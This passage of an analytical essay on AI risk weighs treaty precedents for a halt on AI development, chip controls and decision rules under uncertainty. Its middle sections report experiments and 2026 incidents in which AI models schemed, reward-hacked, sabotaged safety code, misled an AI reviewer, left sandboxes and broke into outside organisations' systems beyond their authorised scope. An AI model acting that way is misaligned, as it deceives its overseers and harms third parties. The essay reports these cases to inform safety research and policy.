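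The treaty has also failed to stop some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and its extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. These failures were dangerous but did not cause a catastrophe. If the pessimists are right, a single violator that succeeded in building superintelligence would be enough to cause one.

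The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a halt would require the leaders in AI to stop. AI of a given capability also becomes three times easier to build each year, which has not been true of bomb fuel. AI companies earn billions from selling to the public, and nuclear weapons have no such market.

The ban on chemical weapons required more of the leading powers. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, agreed to destroy their stockpiles under inspection, and the United States finished destroying the last declared ones in 2023. But these weapons had limited value against a well-protected army, especially for countries with nuclear weapons. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its programme secret, and used sarin again in 2017.

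Biological weapons provide a worse precedent for a ban on research. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons programme. Other governments had suspicions but learned the programme's full scale only from defectors. This history gives reason to doubt that interviews and whistleblowers would expose forbidden AI research quickly, though MIRI's treaty, unlike the convention, would allow inspections.

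The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked better than any of these treaties. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade with outsiders. When factories in eastern China secretly resumed making a banned chemical, scientists measured it in the air, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

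No instrument can detect AI training in the atmosphere, but the hardwired pause copies part of what worked in earlier halts by controlling a few suppliers and giving them another product to sell. Inference-only chips are a good substitute if a company wants to answer customers' questions, but they wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to build the first superintelligence.

Human cloning shows that restraint can last without a binding treaty. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies, but the United States never passed a national ban. Nobody is known to have cloned a baby. Few people wanted to, and a doctor who tried would have put the child at great risk and probably lost their own career. Even so, in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui defied a similar norm and announced the birth of gene-edited twins, for which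 he went to prison. AI developers have much stronger reasons to go ahead, since success would make them rich and their countries more powerful.

Nuclear power is the closest commercial precedent. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no known deaths, but American companies cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next decade and ordered no new ones for about thirty years. Orders had already been falling because reactors were expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. France kept building reactors. An accident can therefore help stop an industry's growth in one country without a ban, particularly when the industry is already struggling, but other countries may not follow.

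The physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI risk, expect a much worse accident to change policy. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that an AI might cut off power to 93 million people for a month and cause two million deaths. After something like that, he expects the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also expresses hope that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world, but doubt about how well restraint between countries would work. Even if a crisis produced the will for a halt, governments would still need time to register chips and train inspectors.

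### Cheating and cheaper training

Recent experience with chip controls is not encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but the Institute for Progress estimates that China still gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing from chips it uses remotely in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips (Hindustan Times, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*).

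Supporters of a joint pause can reply that China never agreed to those controls and had strong reasons to evade them, whereas each side of a treaty would want to prove that it was complying. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests they could do this by letting American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI companies and read messages, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could then enforce even detailed rules, such as a ban on AI doing research by itself. But giving a rival country's inspectors this access would make companies' secrets harder to protect.

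This relies on people because the technical tools are not ready. Jeremie Harris says no existing technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped. Fithian accepts that the tools for checking chips still need work, but argues that inspectors only need to catch cheating on an enormous scale.

That answer weakens as training takes less computing power. The secret project with 1,000 chips would now need decades to repeat Astra's training. After five years of progress at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, it could do so in about two months. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments. But even at a third of that rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, five years of progress would cut the training time to about six years.

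A limit on training does not restrict inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can get better results from an existing model by having it reason for longer, try many answers or work with copies of itself. Chips that run only approved models would help, because regulators could refuse to approve a model that became dangerous with more computing. Regulators would first have to test each model with about as much computing as a determined user might have.

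Both problems suggest that a fixed limit on training would protect people more reliably for years than for decades, though neither means that a halt would fail immediately. A longer halt would need limits that tighten over time, or restrictions on research like those MIRI wants. A halt would be more useful if alignment researchers could make enough progress before the controls became ineffective.

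### Whether China would take the lead

One objection to the United States slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from published ideas, copy methods that others have already tested, and train on the answers of American models (distillation).

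If American companies held their models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Limits on American companies' computing would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, partly because China is short of chips. The analysis supports a modest American slowdown, but it does not show that the United States could halt alone for ten years and stay ahead, since Chinese companies would eventually make progress even without anyone to follow.

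### Power and lost benefits

Any halt would give governments new powers to inspect computers and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that rulers could misuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow and sharing decisions among several countries. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous. If someone built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

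The comparison is fair if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. If it would not, people would accept the surveillance for less benefit. MIRI's treaty would also start with only the United States and China on its governing council, which makes quick decisions easier but gives other countries little say over technology that affects them.

Private companies could gain power too. The hardwired pause proposal warns that the owners of today's best models might become monopolists if nobody could train a competitor. Some investors suspect AI companies of wanting that. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were now large enough to keep out rivals by encouraging and shaping regulation. Price controls or a duty to license models to others could reduce the problem.

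A halt would also delay medicines and other discoveries that stronger AI might bring. Supporters of a halt reply that people have barely begun to use what already exists. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could still use today's chatbots. Access to existing models would make the loss smaller, but some discoveries might be possible only with better ones.

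### Where governments stood in December 2026

None of the proposed halts was close to becoming law. On 30 November, Casar was still calling for his ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, but the Republican-controlled Congress was unlikely to pass it. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress met in January 2027.

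Controls on chips had more support. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei was urging Congress to tighten them by passing the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act. The Commerce Department had already issued a rule on 16 November against the remote use of advanced chips in other countries. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* reports that Republican congressman Michael McCaul expected both parties to support legislation on chip exports in the next Congress.

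The American government had also shown that it could act quickly against a single model. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter in June restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline the same day. This is evidence that officials can halt the use of a product whose maker cooperates, but stopping secret training in another country would be much harder.

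After President Trump hosted President Xi in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, but neither government had agreed to slow development. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* had called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect American dominance.

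Jeremie Harris considers a formal treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. The American and Chinese presidents could make a less formal deal, but a later president could abandon it more easily. Tighter chip controls might give the United States more to offer in a negotiation, but they also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. An independent Chinese supply of advanced chips would remove the bottleneck that the hardwired pause depends on.

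## Experiments on AI systems and responses to real incidents

With no worldwide halt close to adoption, much depends on two hopes. The first is that alignment is turning out easier than the pessimists feared, so that ordinary work may be enough. Researchers have tested this in experiments on current models. The second is that an accident will frighten people into restricting AI before a catastrophe. This hope had its first serious test in 2026, when agents from leading AI companies acted outside their authorised scope and broke into other organisations' systems.

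### Training against scheming

Scheming is especially worrying because it can make every other safety test misleading. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models not to scheme. They wrote a short set of principles against deceiving people and taught the models to reason about them before acting. They then counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming.

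The researchers tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini, a reduction of about thirtyfold from a fairly simple method.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them. Schoen and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

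### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments show how easily training can teach a model something nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

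The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. The code was the same, so the model must have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic conditions. They told a model about some ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse things that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

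The researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Earlier that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had corrected models with this kind of wider misbehaviour by training them on a few hundred good examples.

These results support MIRI's claim that what developers reward only loosely determines what a model learns. But they also suggest that models have a general concept of a good assistant, and that a little training can push them towards it as well as away from it. This is close to what Karnofsky hoped. The remedies still require someone to notice the problem, and testing Anthropic's model only in conversation would not have revealed it.

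### AI systems that do alignment research

If AI can find such remedies itself, safety work might keep up with AI progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI can do this for ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safety rules.

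Five AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and posted the score for the other agents to see. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

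fraction of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined three to five tests for each problem using the geometric mean, so a method scored zero on a problem if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case the best method also improved the score on another test that the agents didn't know about, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the problems did not go away, and in two of the runs on flattery the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

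The agents also beat 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The comparison favours the agents because each human had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher cost $150, so agents can try far more ideas for the same money.

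In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had a model help align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. If each generation could do this for the next, alignment might keep up with the gradual progress Christiano expects.

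That depends on being able to trust the agents' work. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases an agent had only rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating, and the researchers point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

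These results are hard to reconcile with Bensinger's "basically none". But his complaint about patching particular kinds of misbehaviour still applies, because the agents were doing the same thing faster. They had a test for whether each patch worked. They would have no such test for a failure that nobody has thought of, or that appears only in much stronger systems.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how research that lacks such a test could go wrong even if the AI doesn't sabotage it. An honest AI could make systematic mistakes on problems that are hard to check, and people and other AI systems might overlook the same mistakes. The developers would then release a misaligned system while believing they had good evidence of its safety. That would be worse than failing to find a solution, because developers who know they have failed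 can stop.

### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of whether models stay inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could complete only by going outside it:

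| Model | Release in 2026 | Share of tasks in which it went outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

The drop from 39% to 3.1% in five months supports the moderates' view, especially since the models were becoming more capable. It fits Christiano's view that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. But suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, than in those of any other recent Claude model.

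If models behave better when they recognise a test, the measured rate could be much lower than the rate in real use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean that it went outside the sandbox in 31% of the tests it mistook for real work. Nobody knows whether the true figure is anywhere near that. Anthropic accepts that models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also relies on outside testers, reviews of how its staff use the models, and research into the models' inner workings.

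In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made it less certain. It kept the "low" rating in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but thinks the company understates how much its models now speed up AI research.

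### What would separate the two views

Moderates expect current models to behave well in most tests because they think alignment methods work. Pessimists expect the same result, because developers keep training a model until it passes, and because a system that people can still retrain or shut down has little to gain from open rebellion. Good behaviour in these tests is therefore only weak evidence about how systems that people can't check would behave.

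Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They expect a new model to pass its safety tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard. If the model passes, they should raise their estimate that alignment is easy from 50% to about 54%. A result that has a 60% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard should instead raise the estimate from 50% to about 86%.

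Researchers could look for results of the second kind:

| Experiment | Result that would favour the moderates | Result that would favour the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models from recognising tests, then repeat the tests | Misbehaviour stays rare | Misbehaviour rises sharply |
| Apply one safety method, unchanged, to several new generations of models | It keeps working | It fails when models gain new abilities |
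| Have one team secretly give a model a harmful aim, and another team look for it | The second team keeps succeeding as models improve | It succeeds with weak models but not with strong ones |
| Give AI researchers hard alignment questions whose answers only the organisers know | Reviewers catch most of the wrong answers | Reviewers accept many convincing wrong answers |

Schoen and colleagues ran a limited version of the first experiment when they edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased, which somewhat favours the pessimists. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made progress on the third by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, did not. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was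 something to find.

The second experiment might be the most useful, because it comes closest to testing whether lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues tried their methods on larger models, but they didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Even a long run of successes would not fully answer the first-attempt argument, since none of the models would have had a real chance to take over. It would make a sudden failure less likely when models did get that chance, unless they had been waiting for it.

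### The incidents of 2026

For an accident to serve as a warning shot, people have to notice it, blame the AI and not just its operators, then restrict AI development because of it and keep the restrictions in place. The incidents of 2026 show how far that process can get after accidents that did limited damage.

The best-known incident took place from 11 to 13 July, when many AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them rather than to steal its answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

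At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access without permission. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

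None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, so they fall at the mild end of the range that Cappelen and colleagues consider. But the agents did things their makers didn't want, so nobody could blame criminal misuse, though people could still blame careless testing. The companies noticed some of the problems late, which is a bad sign for catching more capable systems in time.

### How people responded

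In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wanted the world to have that option but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their statement is about competition and the danger of automating AI research, and it doesn't mention any accident. Shengjia Zhao, a researcher who commented on it, warned that it would work only if countries acted together and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

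Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed part of their work twice:

| Company | What it stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release | August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its most capable models, and internal use of them | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
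| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, the first stage, in which it learns from huge amounts of data | November to January | At least six weeks |

Anthropic described the first of these pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI described the second in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. METR and Redwood Research later reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production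 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company holding back a product over alignment.

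Political support also grew for a while. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement to include internal and external reviews. A company can carry out such reviews and still build more capable models as fast as it likes. In early November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it described as better at coding and reasoning than their predecessors.

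### The warnings of November

On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, who wrote the deterrence proposal with two others, published a warning that superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying he finds it hard to imagine people controlling unlimited self-improvement, or an AI a thousand times smarter than humans in every field. He called it "lazy" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. He thought a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to change course.

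This was a response to apparent progress in AI, not to an accident. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, with help from Claude. Nobody had verified the proof, but Wang saw it as a sign of how capable AI had become.

In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Fithian, who worked on the hardwired pause, agreed with most of the warning but pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. Wang said separately that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to improve its own AI. Doing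 so could slow progress, but Wang gave no date or limit.

Eight days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay, along with the waiting period and the proposals for legislation. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company was using the time to protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. It had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards. Smaller research projects continued. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to any incident.

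On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass a threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. At the first one, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

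This is a notable change for a company founded to build AI as capable as people. Perplexity is useful for setting a limit because developers can measure it during training, before they know everything a model can do. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss some of the progress that worries people most.

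### A lasting restriction or a brief interruption

These were arguably the first steps towards lasting restrictions. The pauses in the summer and September dealt with particular failures, while Anthropic's November delay was longer and did not follow a new accident. OpenAI moved from repairing its systems to proposing a limit on how capable they should become. Both companies accepted some disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI admitted that its September pause had hurt it competitively.

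The Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections had also made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day it announced its delay. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, since the shares had fallen the week before, but they evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster.

The case for a brief interruption rests on what the companies have done. In the four months after OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, it paused twice for a total of 25 days, and neither pause stopped all its work. Greenblatt's Plan B, by comparison, would give safety researchers one to three years. Each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and neither could be sure that its rivals would do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals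 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggested in September that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

The accidents also led mostly to repairs. Cappelen and colleagues thought a warning shot would lead to a ban only if people doubted that a small repair would be enough. OpenAI resumed training in October because it had repaired the weaknesses it found, so the better defences, though useful, also removed the reason for stopping.

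It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the accidents. They clearly caused OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's less favourable estimate of risk. But by November, people seemed at least as worried about AI solving famous problems and helping to build its successors as about accidents. If so, visible progress might persuade people to restrict AI even without a disaster. However, it also makes stronger AI look more valuable and gives companies and governments another reason not to fall behind.

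So far the responses look mostly like brief interruptions, with the beginnings of something that could last. The incidents are evidence that accidents can make companies stop for a few weeks, but not yet that the world will accept a binding limit in time. That would require a law or agreement that still applied after a company had fixed its latest problem and wanted to resume.

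## Choosing what to do when the probabilities are in doubt

Governments and companies have to decide how far to restrain AI before anyone knows how dangerous it will be. Two officials could agree about every experiment and incident so far and still recommend different policies, because they may disagree about what a halt would achieve, what would be lost, or how to act under uncertainty.

### A worked example

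Suppose ordinary efforts fail with probability *p*, and failure causes a loss of 100. A halt would avert 30% of that loss, perhaps by giving alignment researchers more time, but would itself cause a loss of 5 whether or not it was needed.

| | Loss if ordinary efforts would have succeeded | Loss if they would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 100 |
| Halt | 5 | 75 |
| Halt that might cause a disaster itself | 10 | 80 |

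The last row includes a 5% risk that the halt leads to an equally bad disaster, such as a nuclear war over enforcement. This risk adds 5 to the average loss.

The standard way to compare the options is expected value, which means multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The expected loss is 100*p* without a halt and 70*p* + 5 with one, so the halt is better when 30*p* is more than 5, or *p* is above about 17%. If the halt might cause a disaster itself, its expected loss is 70*p* + 10, and *p* has to be above about 33% for the halt to be better.

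Someone who puts *p* at 5%, a common answer in surveys of AI researchers, should oppose this halt, and someone who shares MIRI's estimate of 90% should support it. But people can also disagree about the other numbers. If the halt averted only 10% of the loss, *p* would have to be above 50% to justify it, but if it averted 60%, *p* would only have to be above about 8%. A person who thinks *p* is 40% might oppose a halt because they expect widespread cheating, while someone who thinks *p* is 10% might support one because they expect it to hold.

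A minister who can't tell which experts are right can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If the pessimists say 90% and the sceptics say 2%, the average is about 17% when she gives the pessimists a one-in-six chance of being right, and it passes 33% when she gives them a 36% chance. She can therefore support a halt while thinking that the pessimists are probably wrong, provided that the halt would work as well as the example assumes.

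Expected value can mislead because the result looks more exact than the guesses it is based on. The calculation also counts a loss of 100 as 20 times as bad as a loss of 5, and people may disagree about how to compare extinction with an expensive halt.

### Rules that do without a probability

People who can't agree on *p* may prefer minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the loss someone suffers and the smallest loss they could have had in the same circumstances. If ordinary efforts would have succeeded, the regret from halting is 5. If they would have failed, the regret from not halting is 25. The rule therefore favors halting. With the added disaster risk, the figures are 10 and 20, so it still does. The calculation doesn't use *p*, so the result is the same whether *p* is 1% or 99%.

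This is also the rule's weakness. It would recommend the halt even if *p* were one in a million, when the halt would avert an average loss of only 0.00003 while causing a loss of 5. With two options and two outcomes, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with *p* set at 50%. People who use the rule to avoid guessing have in effect guessed that the chances are even, which is the mistake MIRI illustrates with the lottery ticket.

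The answer can also change with how people list the outcomes, even when the risks stay the same. The table averages the 5% disaster risk into the harm from the halt, so it already relies on a probability. Suppose the disaster is listed as a separate outcome. In the case where ordinary efforts would have succeeded but the halt causes a war, the regret from halting is 105. The regret from not halting is at most 95, even if the halt would have averted the whole loss. Minimax regret now favours not halting.

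Others appeal to precaution, which in its mild form means guarding against a grave danger without waiting for proof. The strict form forbids anything that nobody has shown to be safe. It gives no guidance here because nobody has shown that a worldwide halt is safe either.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Its main comparison is with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it in 1986 despite warnings from engineers. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* uses this to answer critics who may object that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people who have to decide must work with rough and contested estimates.

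Another objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is that if tiny probabilities matter, someone could stop almost anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The reply is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't settle whether to halt. In the worked example, even a 10% chance of failure is too low to justify halting.

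### When the argument itself may be wrong

A probability estimate usually depends on an argument that may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed argument.

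Such mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. An American particle accelerator ran for five years before anyone noticed a flaw in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be here to observe it if they had.

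Doubt about the underlying argument raises very low estimates, lowers very high ones, and makes little difference to moderate ones. For example, a sceptic might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the sceptic's argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall estimate rises to about 1.1%. A pessimist who starts at 95% might accept a 20% chance that their argument is flawed, and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is. Their estimate then falls to 82%.

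Both have revised their estimates a lot, but neither would change their mind about the halt in the worked example. Even if the chance of catastrophe were only 10% when the pessimist's argument is flawed, *p* would fall below 17% only if the pessimist gave the argument less than an 8% chance of being sound.

Doubt about a pessimist's argument moves the estimate towards the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which need not be 50%. Pessimists say that chance can still be high, because ignorance about a hard engineering task doesn't favour success. Yudkowsky compares this to rocketry, where someone who misunderstands rockets should expect an explosion, not an even chance of reaching orbit. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% even when the argument is flawed, a 20% chance of a flaw lowers the estimate only from 95% to 94%.

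Nielsen gives a similar reason to distrust elaborate safety schemes. He imagines a soup with 123 ingredients that becomes deadly if the cook gets any of them wrong by more than 1%. Nobody should eat it, however good the recipe, because an assistant will eventually leave out an ingredient.

The pessimists' answer is sound if a safe AI, like a rocket or this soup, needs a long list of exact properties. But they may be wrong about that, and if they are, the chance of catastrophe could be low. Their answer also applies only to making superintelligence safe. Ignorance about whether anyone will build it, or whether governments will stop them, doesn't give us the same reason to expect catastrophe.

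Ord and colleagues recommend supporting an estimate with several independent arguments, so that one mistake does not ruin the case. Physicists did this when they argued that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole. They expected any black hole to evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Even if both arguments were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

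Pessimists argue, among other things, that training will give AI the wrong goals and that good behaviour in tests will not last. Both arguments would be weaker if training reliably instilled good goals.

### Harms that nobody has listed

The formula for a flawed argument assumes that people know which catastrophe they are trying to predict. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the larger problem with advanced AI is that nobody has thought of many of the possible harms. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on past experience can estimate only the first kind.

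Insurers often model the total loss over some period as a sum:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

Here N is the random number of disasters, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, insurers need to know roughly how large the losses could be, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

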